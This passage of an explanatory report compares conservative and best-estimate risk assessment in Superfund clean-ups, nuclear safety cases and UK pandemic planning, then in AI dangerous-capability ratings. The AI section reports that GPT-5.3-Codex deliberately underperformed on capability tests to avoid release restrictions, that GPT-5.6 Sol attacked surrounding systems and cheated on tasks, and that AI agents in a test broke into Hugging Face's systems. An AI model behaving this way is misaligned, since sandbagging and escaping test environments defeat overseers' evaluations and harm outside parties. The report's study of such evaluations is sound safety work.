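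They feared that the comparison could have blocked the lead rule, but the rule went ahead. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was fewer than four cancers a year, less than a thousandth of the possible 5,000 deaths from lead. Further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene emissions overall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters by filling up with leaded petrol. Officials had two unequally cautious estimates, but the difference in caution did not change the decision.

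Nichols and Zeckhauser believed that other cases had worse outcomes. They cite a review by John Morrall, which found that regulations against health hazards, in practice mostly cancer, tended to cost much more per life saved than safety regulations. Inflated risk estimates could explain this difference by drawing money towards cancer prevention. But the difference is weak evidence about the cause, since Congress and the public may have wanted to spend more on preventing cancer regardless of the estimates.

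### Cleaning up Superfund sites

Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the effect of conservative inputs across 141 sites in Superfund, the American clean-up programme. For each site, they compared the risk calculated from the EPA's conservative values with that calculated from means. The study varied the concentration of contaminants, how long people were exposed, and how much they swallowed.

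Viscusi and colleagues found that conservative values gave risk estimates 27 times higher than means did. With means, over 40% of the sites that required cleanup would have moved into the range where the EPA could choose whether to act. Three threefold overstatements multiply to 27, so no single input has to be extreme. Their analysis kept other conservative assumptions in place, so the full effect might be larger.

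Viscusi and Hamilton (1996), in *Cleaning Up Superfund*, put the average cost of a clean-up at $25.7 million. At that cost, moving 40 out of every 100 sites into the discretionary range would make about $1 billion of work optional. The saving would probably be smaller, since the EPA could still decide to clean up many of those sites, and they may cost less than average to clean up.

This is much stronger evidence than an invented example, but it shows only how sites would be classified, not what the EPA would have done or how many people would have become ill. Better estimates might have changed decisions less than the 40% suggests. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton examined clean-up decisions at 130 sites and found that regulators' target risk levels depended largely on political factors and biased perceptions of risk. The regulators also failed to distinguish risks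 to people already living near a site from risks to people whose exposure was hypothetical.

Mean estimates would not have corrected every misallocation either. An Independent Institute review of the two economists' work compares two sites. Spending $200 million would probably prevent one cancer at the first and four at the second, because more people are exposed at the second. A regulator who looks only at the risk to an individual will miss this difference. *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defends attention to individuals. Pollution may reach only a few people near a site, and a regulator who counts total cases may leave it there "unless its victims are lucky enough to be many in number". The article also reports that many of the practices the economists criticised had changed since they began their research, so their figures may not describe the later programme.

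### When the budget is fixed

Whipple argues that conservative estimates do not protect health in most situations. Much of his argument turns on whether total spending on safety is limited. Suppose a regulator can control a familiar hazard or an uncertain one:

| | Familiar hazard | Uncertain hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of control | £10 million | £10 million |
| Deaths prevented, mean estimate | 10 | 5 |
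| Deaths prevented, conservative estimate | 10 | 50 |

If spending has no limit, the regulator can judge each hazard separately. Suppose she requires any control that costs less than £1.5 million per death prevented. With mean estimates, she controls only the familiar hazard and prevents 10 deaths for £10 million. With conservative estimates, she controls both hazards and prevents an expected 15 deaths for £20 million. People are safer, but preventing the extra five deaths costs £2 million each, which is more than she meant to pay. Whipple calls conservatism protective "but at a price" when decisions are made one at a time.

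If she has only £10 million, she must choose one hazard. Conservative estimates lead her to choose the uncertain one, so she prevents an expected 5 deaths instead of 10.

Whipple sees merit in both views of public spending. Regulators have limited staff and scientific support, but Congress sets no ceiling on what the country spends on reducing risks, and industry pays most of the cost. Industry may still resist if the total grows too large. But uncertain risks worry the public, so politicians may find extra money for them that they would not have spent on familiar risks. A factory with a fixed annual safety budget is closer to the case in which conservatism does harm.

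Even with unlimited money, reducing one risk can increase another. An electricity company has to supply power, so if regulators make nuclear plants unattractive, it may burn more coal. The net change in risk is what matters, and rating one option's risks more cautiously than the other's can make the more dangerous option look safer.

Talbot Page made the opposing case in a 1978 analysis that Whipple discusses. Like Finkel, he thought missing a real danger was usually far worse than controlling a harmless substance. If missing a danger is 50 times as bad, a regulator should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 2%. Page proposed treating a substance as hazardous if there was "at least a reasonable doubt" about its safety. Whipple accepts this for products such as food colourings, which people can easily do without.

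Page's rule puts the caution in the threshold for action, where Nichols and Zeckhauser would prefer it, rather than in the estimate. But it assumes that the regulator can afford to act every time a risk passes the threshold.

These results come from models and show what would happen under stated assumptions. They are difficult to test against experience because overestimates of risk are harder to notice than underestimates. Whipple observes that an overcontrolled risk usually gets no further attention once the money has been spent, although society goes on paying, while an undercontrolled one may be discovered when it harms people. Regulators therefore see their overestimates less often than their underestimates, which encourages more caution.

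### Needless equipment and new hazards

The Safety Case Forum gives several examples of the effects of cautious assessments at British nuclear sites. At one site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, so the operator installed an interlock to keep people out whenever it detected gamma rays. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock worked, but the radiation was too weak to trigger it or to be a real concern.

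That mistake mainly wasted money and credibility, but caution can also create a new hazard, as it did with a tank of radioactive liquid that heats itself. Designers gave the tank four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid it might hold, but apparently gave little thought to overcooling. The tank became too cold, so the operators shut down two coils and ran the others at low flow. They also had an instruction for bringing an idle coil back into use. Nobody seems to have considered that an idle coil might leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would then flow out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. A later safety review found the danger, and the operators withdrew the instruction. Nobody received an unusual dose.

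Caution can also delay an improvement. Planners at one site wanted to move packages out of a store to make them more secure. They thought they needed a robot because they had based the radiation level on the most radioactive package. When they looked at the whole range of packages, they found that workers could safely move them by hand, and the site became more secure much sooner.

The Forum also warns that an overcautious analysis may lead to extra inspections, which expose workers to radiation. It gives no figures, but the accident used earlier to compare conservative and realistic doses can illustrate the problem. The conservative calculation put a worker's annual risk of death at 3 in a million, and the realistic one put it at 0.15 in a million. Suppose extra inspections would remove that risk entirely but give the worker a dose of 0.02 mSv a year. By the Forum's formula, this dose carries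 a risk of 1 in a million a year. The inspections would therefore increase the worker's realistic risk more than sixfold, even though they look worthwhile on the conservative figure.

The exaggeration can be large. One operator's worst-case doses were about 200 times its best estimates, which were already cautious. Those figures come from actual assessments, but the Forum does not report what the operator spent because of them.

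The Forum says its examples are based on real cases. They establish that overcaution can waste money and create hazards, but not how often it does. The Forum chose them to illustrate its advice, does not name the sites, and represents companies that pay for the safeguards. It also omits cases in which a cautious margin turned out to be needed, which are just as relevant to whether caution is worthwhile.

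### Hidden optimism during maintenance

A conservative estimate can make a plant look safer than it is in one respect. Operators regularly take safety equipment out of service for maintenance, often on the grounds that the risk rises only briefly. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) shows that cautious failure rates weaken this argument.

He imagines a plant with two independent barriers, either of which can prevent an accident. The conservative estimate is that each fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and the best estimate is 1 in 1,000. During maintenance, only one barrier is left:

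| | Conservative | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with both barriers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Failure with one barrier | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Increase during maintenance | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of annual risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 12% | 58% |
| Share of annual risk from 4 days of maintenance | 53% | 92% |

As with the warehouse sprinklers, an analyst who exaggerates how often a barrier fails understates how much the plant depends on it.

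Suppose the operator allows any outage that adds no more than 20% to the annual risk. The operator approves 12 hours of maintenance because it adds about 14% on the conservative figures, but on the best estimates it adds 137%. The operator would also see little point in shortening the outage, although more than half of the real risk occurs during those 12 hours.

The conservative calculation still gives a higher absolute risk in every row, so comparing it with a fixed limit will not lead a manager to accept too much risk. The calculation is optimistic only when she uses it to compare one state of the plant with another. El-Shanawany proves the general result for independent barriers, but his numbers are hypothetical and do not show how many real outages operators have wrongly approved. If one fault could disable both barriers, the plant would already be less safe with both in service, and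 the increase during maintenance would be smaller.

He also thinks conservative numbers give analysts false confidence that they have allowed for accidents missing from their models. He cites three severe reactor accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. He takes this rate as a strong sign that risk models may omit important causes, though he accepts that the reactors differed in design and location.

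### Ratings that were too low

The nuclear author who entered a fire frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, after two fires in ten years, made the opposite error. Even if staff had removed the causes of 99% of the risk, the remaining frequency would be 1 in 500 a year, 20 times his figure. The Safety Case Forum points out that there may well be other causes that have not yet led to a fire.

The Forum does not report that a fire followed. A much larger and better documented underestimate came before the Covid-19 pandemic, when the British government rated the risk of a new infectious disease with a method that was meant to be cautious.

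The method used a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of each emergency. Officials estimated its likelihood and impact and used it to plan their response. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, which appeared in July 2024, the national assessments contained only two such scenarios for infectious disease. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was an outbreak of some other emerging disease. They assumed these numbers of deaths:

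| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 is not influenza, and it killed far more than 200 people. The Department of Health and Social Care had based its worst case for other diseases solely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. It did so even though its expert committee, which thought a similar event likely, had warned that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The Inquiry called it a fundamental error to leave a coronavirus pandemic out of the assessments, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made one foreseeable.

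The two scenarios were also cautious to different degrees. In 2019, the influenza figure excluded the effect of any government countermeasures, while the figure for other diseases was calculated on the assumption that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Part of the 4,100-fold difference between the figures therefore came from these assumptions rather than from the diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry complained that the assessments did not always state their assumptions about countermeasures.

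A briefing for the health secretary mismatched likelihood and consequence, much like the petrol tank's rating. It gave the probability of an influenza pandemic as 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the worst-case impact as 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is right only if every pandemic is as bad as the worst case.

### Did the high rating help?

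Pandemics had a high priority, since influenza had been rated the country's most serious civil emergency risk since 2005. The Inquiry found that this did not lead to adequate preparation, even for influenza. Planners focused on coping with the deaths in the scenario instead of preventing them. Matt Hancock, a former health secretary, told the Inquiry that the national register assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and did not mention action to prevent it. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, only "half" agreed, because he thought officials also needed a plan for when prevention failed.

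Witnesses and the Inquiry disagreed about how the worst case affected decisions once the pandemic began. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*, Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, testified that the government was slow to act because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was and too little on what would probably happen. The Inquiry's second report found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected in the worst case, yet failed to act urgently in February 2020. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* quotes the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, calling February a "lost month".

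The Inquiry wanted assessors to examine several scenarios for each risk, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case, and to give less weight to likelihood. Katharine Hammond, who had run the secretariat responsible for the assessments, replied that it lacked the capacity to prepare multiple pandemic scenarios. This is a version of the fixed-budget problem, because officials who give little weight to likelihood still have to choose which of many severe scenarios to examine in the limited time they have.

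The Inquiry has strong evidence that the rating was too low and that planning neglected other diseases, because it had access to internal documents and sworn testimony. The number of lives a better rating would have saved is harder to know. Even if the 2014 and 2019 assessments had listed a coronavirus pandemic, the government might still have failed to build a testing system, as it failed to prepare adequately for influenza.

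### Changes since the pandemic

In 2022, the UK government added broader pandemic and emerging-disease scenarios to its risk assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry welcomed this but thought the work was unfinished. Its 2024 *Inquiry Recommendations* called for an approach that no longer relies on single worst cases, covers prevention as well as consequences, and considers how risks combine.

The UK government (2025) replied that it already updated the assessment several times a year instead of waiting for a new edition. It agreed not to base planning on one worst case alone and promised to make other scenarios more prominent. However, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, it still considered a plausible and challenging worst case the right benchmark for developing a general response. It therefore kept the conservative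 scenario for deciding what the country should be able to cope with.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett wrote that the improvements so far had "not fundamentally altered" the central systems for emergencies. By July 2025, the UK government had set up panels of outside experts to challenge the assumptions behind its ratings. It planned to begin a review of the method late that year. It had also started work on a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which would consider the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios alongside their impact. These changes address the faults that the Inquiry found, but they do not yet show that the ratings have improved or that lives have been saved.

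## Rating dangerous capabilities of AI models

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. The threshold fixes the consequence in advance, so assessors only judge whether the model has reached it. If the tests are inconclusive, assessors must choose between a central estimate and a high one, as a team filling in a risk matrix does.

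Companies describe these thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one that the company's models reach if they can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. These definitions do not quantify "significantly" or "meaningfully".

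*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how AI developers look for evidence of dangerous capabilities. They can start by running a new model on standard benchmarks. If it scores consistently lower than a model they have already judged safe, they can usually stop there. Otherwise, they can ask experts which steps usually stop people who attempt a given harm, and test whether the model removes those obstacles. If no obstacle clearly remains, they can simulate much of the process, for example by having novices attempt a harmless version with and without the model. This takes longer but gives better evidence of what would happen in the real world.

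### Two burdens of proof

Suppose the tests leave a range of plausible values for how much a model helps. Under a rule-out standard, assessors treat the model as over the threshold unless the whole range is below it. This standard is conservative because uncertainty raises the rating. If assessors must instead show that the model is dangerous, they treat it as under the threshold unless the whole range is above it, so uncertainty lowers the rating.

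Anthropic's policy uses a rule-out standard, which requires the company to strengthen its safeguards if a model has reached a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one.

The burden of proof also affects companies' incentives to test. A company that tests little is left with a wide range of risk estimates. If the danger must be ruled out, the company can avoid adding safeguards only by collecting better evidence. If someone must first show the danger, the company can avoid safeguards by testing less. Finkel defended high default estimates for chemicals on similar grounds.

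### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. All worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

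The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI managed it, and five without. Nine successes are too few to measure an effect, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks in the trial. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It gave the following estimates of uplift, meaning the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it:

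| Measure | Estimated uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, simple count | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Suppose a company had set its threshold at an uplift of 2, meaning that the model doubles a novice's chance of success. The safeguards it applied would then depend on the burden of proof. For a typical task, the best estimate of 1.42 is below the threshold, but the upper bound of 2.62 is above it. A company would apply its ordinary safeguards if it used the best estimate or waited for proof of danger, and stricter ones if it had to rule the danger out. The same would be true for any row of the table. Not all three estimates indicate that AI helped, but every upper bound is above 2.

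If the uncertainty about the typical task is roughly lognormal, the uplift has about a 13% chance of being more than 2. An assessor could rule that out with 85% confidence but not with 95%. A company could also compare the two possible mistakes, as Talbot Page did for hazardous substances. With a 13% chance of danger, stricter safeguards are worthwhile if leaving them out when they are needed is more than about seven times as bad as adding them when they are not.

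The trial's lack of precision makes the burden of proof matter more. Suppose researchers ran more trials of the same precision, each on a model with a different true uplift. With the same threshold of 2, the chance that a company would rate each model as over the threshold is:

| True uplift | Over unless ruled out | Best estimate | Over only if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 42% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
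| 1.4 | 80% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 90% | 24% |

A company with a rule-out standard would have about a 40% chance of giving the stricter rating to a model that didn't help novices, and a company that waited for proof would have about a 75% chance of missing a model that tripled their success. Better trials would reduce both errors, but recruiting more people would have a limited effect because part of the interval's width comes from differences between tasks.

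Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small. Because so few people succeeded without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. They had planned for much higher success rates, which the experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey also expected. On average, those forecasters expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it, an uplift of 2.25. A company relying on best estimates would have put the models over the invented threshold before the trial, based on that forecast, and under it afterward.

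The trial tested the models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. Developers have released much more capable models since, so the upper bound of 2.62 does not apply to them. Even for the models tested, the result could be too high or too low. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simplified. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous answers, but they still warn against treating the result as a worst case.

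### Ratings without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold not to need them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told the company that the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tried.

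The rating changed both the product and the company's security. Anthropic added classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to look for ways to get past them, and it let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To protect the model from theft, the company used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which would make the model's very large files slow to steal. Anthropic had started preparing these measures before it needed them, partly to find their faults early. It said it might remove them if it later showed that the model was below the threshold.

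OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as High capability in biology, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

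The test results were mixed. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model beat a strong individual scientist but not the consensus of experts. It scored below the median expert on a test of fixing faulty laboratory procedures. Seven biosecurity experts each spent several hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but it also gave wrong details that could set a less experienced person back by months.

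The High rating led to extra safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent would refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and that OpenAI's systems would flag suspicious requests for experts to review. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary on the launch, quotes OpenAI's list of safeguards, which includes always-on classifiers and monitors that check the model's reasoning.

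In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity, to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, covering the discovery of flaws, consistency, and complete attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. For example, the simulated networks had weaker defences than a well-protected target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High. Evidence against the rating came from Irregular, an outside security company, which ran the model on a set of realistic attacks with several stages. The model completed none of them.

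OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitored conversations for misuse. It sent some suspicious traffic to a less capable model, and people who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep using them. The Decoder reported that paying ChatGPT users got the model first and that software developers would get access later, but it did not link that order to the rating.

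### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the clearest test of a precautionary rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model acted on its own, including training and testing.

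On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In tests by security experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. This was direct evidence of the ability the threshold describes, whereas the evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex had only failed to rule out a High rating.

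The company also delayed some training, pausing certain work for two weeks and holding back a large training run until 28 August. It did so partly because of the rating and partly to secure its training systems after AI agents running an earlier OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), but at first planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

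If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have had no Critical rating to act on during those 25 days of development. The precaution also turned out to be correct, so it mostly meant starting necessary work early. One case is not enough to estimate how often a "cannot rule out" rating will prove right, but it shows that a model can go from doubtful to confirmed in less than a month, which leaves little time to build safeguards after the proof arrives.

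### When every model passes

A rule-out standard becomes less useful as models improve, because each new model passes the old tests. In July 2025, all the models that OpenAI compared on a virology test scored above the average human expert, including the much older GPT-4o. Such a test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in a new model or show which of two models is more dangerous. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary High rating in biology as ChatGPT agent, and by the following February it was routinely treating its recent models that way. The rating still determines which safeguards apply, but it no longer distinguishes a model that barely reaches the threshold from one far beyond it. A matrix has the same problem when conservative ratings put most of its risks in the top columns.

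Harder tests can restore some of the difference between models' scores. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to replace benchmarks that no longer distinguish between models. Astra scored 100% on one public benchmark of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

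Cheating can widen the range of estimates as much as saturation does. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week, the model would be well under or far over it depending on the scoring method. A rule-out standard would put the model over any threshold up to 270 hours. Running the same tasks again would not narrow the range, because it depends on a judgement about what cheating shows about ability. In OpenAI's own tests without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems, instead of solving the set task, 56% of the time.

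### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Some critics think even a rule-out standard relies too much on test results. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviews the frameworks of five developers. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, but in their own names. They argue that a test can show only the minimum a model can do, because another user might get more out of it with better instructions or further training. A company that treats a low score as the limit of a model's abilities will therefore sometimes clear a dangerous model, and they found that none of the frameworks adequately allowed for this. The frameworks also didn't require companies to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, whether from listed dangers or unforeseen ones.

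The documents they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, before any of the ratings described above. Those ratings partly address the criticism. Both companies imposed safeguards without proof, and OpenAI describes the results in its ChatGPT agent report as lower bounds. OpenAI also counts a refusal as a correct answer when it compares a biology score with a threshold, because a model that refuses may well be able to answer. GPT-5.2 refused or deflected 30% of the questions on one of OpenAI's biology tests.

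But the main objection still stands, because a company can rule out a danger only by treating a low score as the most the model can do. OpenAI had rated earlier models below High in cybersecurity because they failed at least one of its three tests. That inference is safe only if a model with the ability would pass all three. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 60% of the simulated networks, while the later GPT-5.2-Codex solved only 53% and failed on two that the older model had solved. The newer model may have been worse at those tasks, or the test may not reliably measure what a model can do.

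A model might also do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI included this finding in the document where it used two tests to rule out a High rating for AI self-improvement. A low score is weaker evidence of low ability when a model may recognise a test and underperform on purpose, although Apollo's finding does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex did so on those two tests.

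Collman and colleagues are also right that the companies leave out the probabilities. OpenAI did not say whether "cannot rule out" meant a 5% or a 60% chance that Astra was Critical, and Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4 gave no figure either. Readers therefore cannot tell how cautious either company was. Finkel's labels were meant to address this complaint. A company could publish its best estimate and its confidence beside the rating. For the biology trial, it could report an estimated uplift of 1.4 and a 13% chance of an uplift above 2, and say that the evidence is weak for any model newer than those tested. Estimating the total risk from dangers nobody has listed is much harder. A figure would show what the company believes, but outsiders would have little evidence to check it against.

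The Hugging Face break-in supports another of their criticisms, that Anthropic's framework had standards for releasing and securing models but none for training them. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models, before it had rated any of them Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. A more cautious rating would have helped only if it had brought those safeguards into the testing environment. OpenAI has since extended its controls to training and testing, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework.

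### What over-rating costs

Safeguards against misuse also obstruct people with good reasons to use a model. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some legitimate requests, though it expects them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. The classifiers also add moderately to its computing costs. The drawbacks were greater for Astra. OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Those affected would include defenders trying to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gave no figure for how much legitimate work the safeguards would stop, so outsiders cannot weigh the benefit against the disruption.

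Precautionary ratings could also lose people's trust, as Nichols and Zeckhauser feared inflated risk estimates would. It is easy to overlook that a rating is only precautionary. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the first model that "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI had said in its own document only that it could not rule this out. About six months earlier, Semafor (2025) had reported the precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent under the headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*. Readers who see many such warnings and no attacks may start to ignore them, though these reports don't show that this has happened. OpenAI kept the two kinds of finding separate for Astra by announcing first that it could not rule out Critical and later that the model met the threshold.

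*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without waiting for definitive evidence. A more critical review of the same launch, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that outsiders had almost no way to check whether the company had put the required security in place. This matters because a cautious rating protects people only if the safeguards attached to it exist and work.

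The record so far favours the rule-out standard in cybersecurity, where OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra within weeks. The standard is harder to judge in biology. The novices in the trial used Claude Opus 4 and, briefly, GPT-5, both of which had precautionary ratings, but the result neither confirms nor refutes either rating. The case for keeping the safeguards is that they are fairly narrow and the harm they guard against could be enormous. The case for caution is weaker when it means stopping development altogether, because a mistaken rating then has much worse consequences.

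Anthropic's promise to reconsider its rating is a sensible protection against staying too cautious for too long, but it works only if someone produces evidence good enough to lower the rating. Even if a model gave novices no help, a trial as imprecise as the one in 2025 would often fail to provide that evidence.

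## Setting risk tiers for AI under uncertainty

When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer knows which safeguards to add but not how much harm to expect with or without them. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) want developers to link capabilities and safeguards to expected harm. They define risk tiers as categories "based on expected harm", with the safeguards for each category fixed in advance. Their paper followed a meeting held by Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where experts from government, industry, academia and civil society worked towards a common standard.

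### From a harm to a boundary

Building a tier involves describing how AI could cause harm, estimating the harm's severity and likelihood, drawing a boundary between more and less acceptable risks, and choosing safeguards for each side. Caputo and colleagues borrow the risk matrix from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their example, society might accept an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm or a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the lesser harm or a 5% chance of the serious one.

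A single threshold of expected harm can produce all four verdicts only if the serious harm is between about 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant harm. If the serious harm is 1,000 times as bad, the accepted 1% chance of it has more than ten times the expected harm of the rejected 95% chance of the insignificant harm. A matrix can therefore contradict the definition of the tiers unless its designers put numbers on severity as well as likelihood, as the paper also recommends.

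Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, derive capability thresholds from a limit on risk. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the path from an AI model's abilities to a harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

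Here is an example with invented numbers. A regulator will accept an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that someone succeeds in a certain kind of biological attack. About 200 people a year attempt one, and each has a one in a million chance of succeeding without AI. If an AI model multiplies each person's chance by u, the extra risk is:

200 × (1 in 1,000,000) × (u − 1)

This reaches 1 in 10,000 when u is 1.5. If safeguards stop nine in ten of these people from getting the model's help, it reaches the limit only when u is 6. The developer then has three tiers:

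| Effect on a person's chance of success | Required safeguards |
|---|---|
| Multiplies it by less than 1.5 | Ordinary ones |
| Multiplies it by 1.5 to 6 | Safeguards that stop at least nine in ten misusers |
| Multiplies it by more than 6 | No release without stronger safeguards |

The boundaries depend on the number of attempts, which a developer cannot learn by testing its model. If there were 20 attempts a year instead of 200, the first boundary would be 6 instead of 1.5. Governments are more likely to know such figures, so Caputo and colleagues want them to supply estimates of what malicious groups can do.

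The limit also depends on what it covers. According to Koessler and colleagues, American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. In the biological example, the limit covers one kind of attack and one AI model. If five developers each had a model just under the limit, together the models would add a risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year.

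Other industries give little guidance on what level of risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a likelihood of 1 in a million a year, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels require at most 1 in 100 billion. Adding a safety margin could not resolve this 100,000-fold difference.

Caputo and colleagues would define risk tiers with numbers wherever possible. They think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because organisations already report attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. For risks that nobody can quantify, they would base the tiers on scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it lower down. They would use capability-based tiers only as a last resort. Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capability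 tests are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. They would let a calculation like the one above inform a threshold but not determine it.

### Where caution belongs

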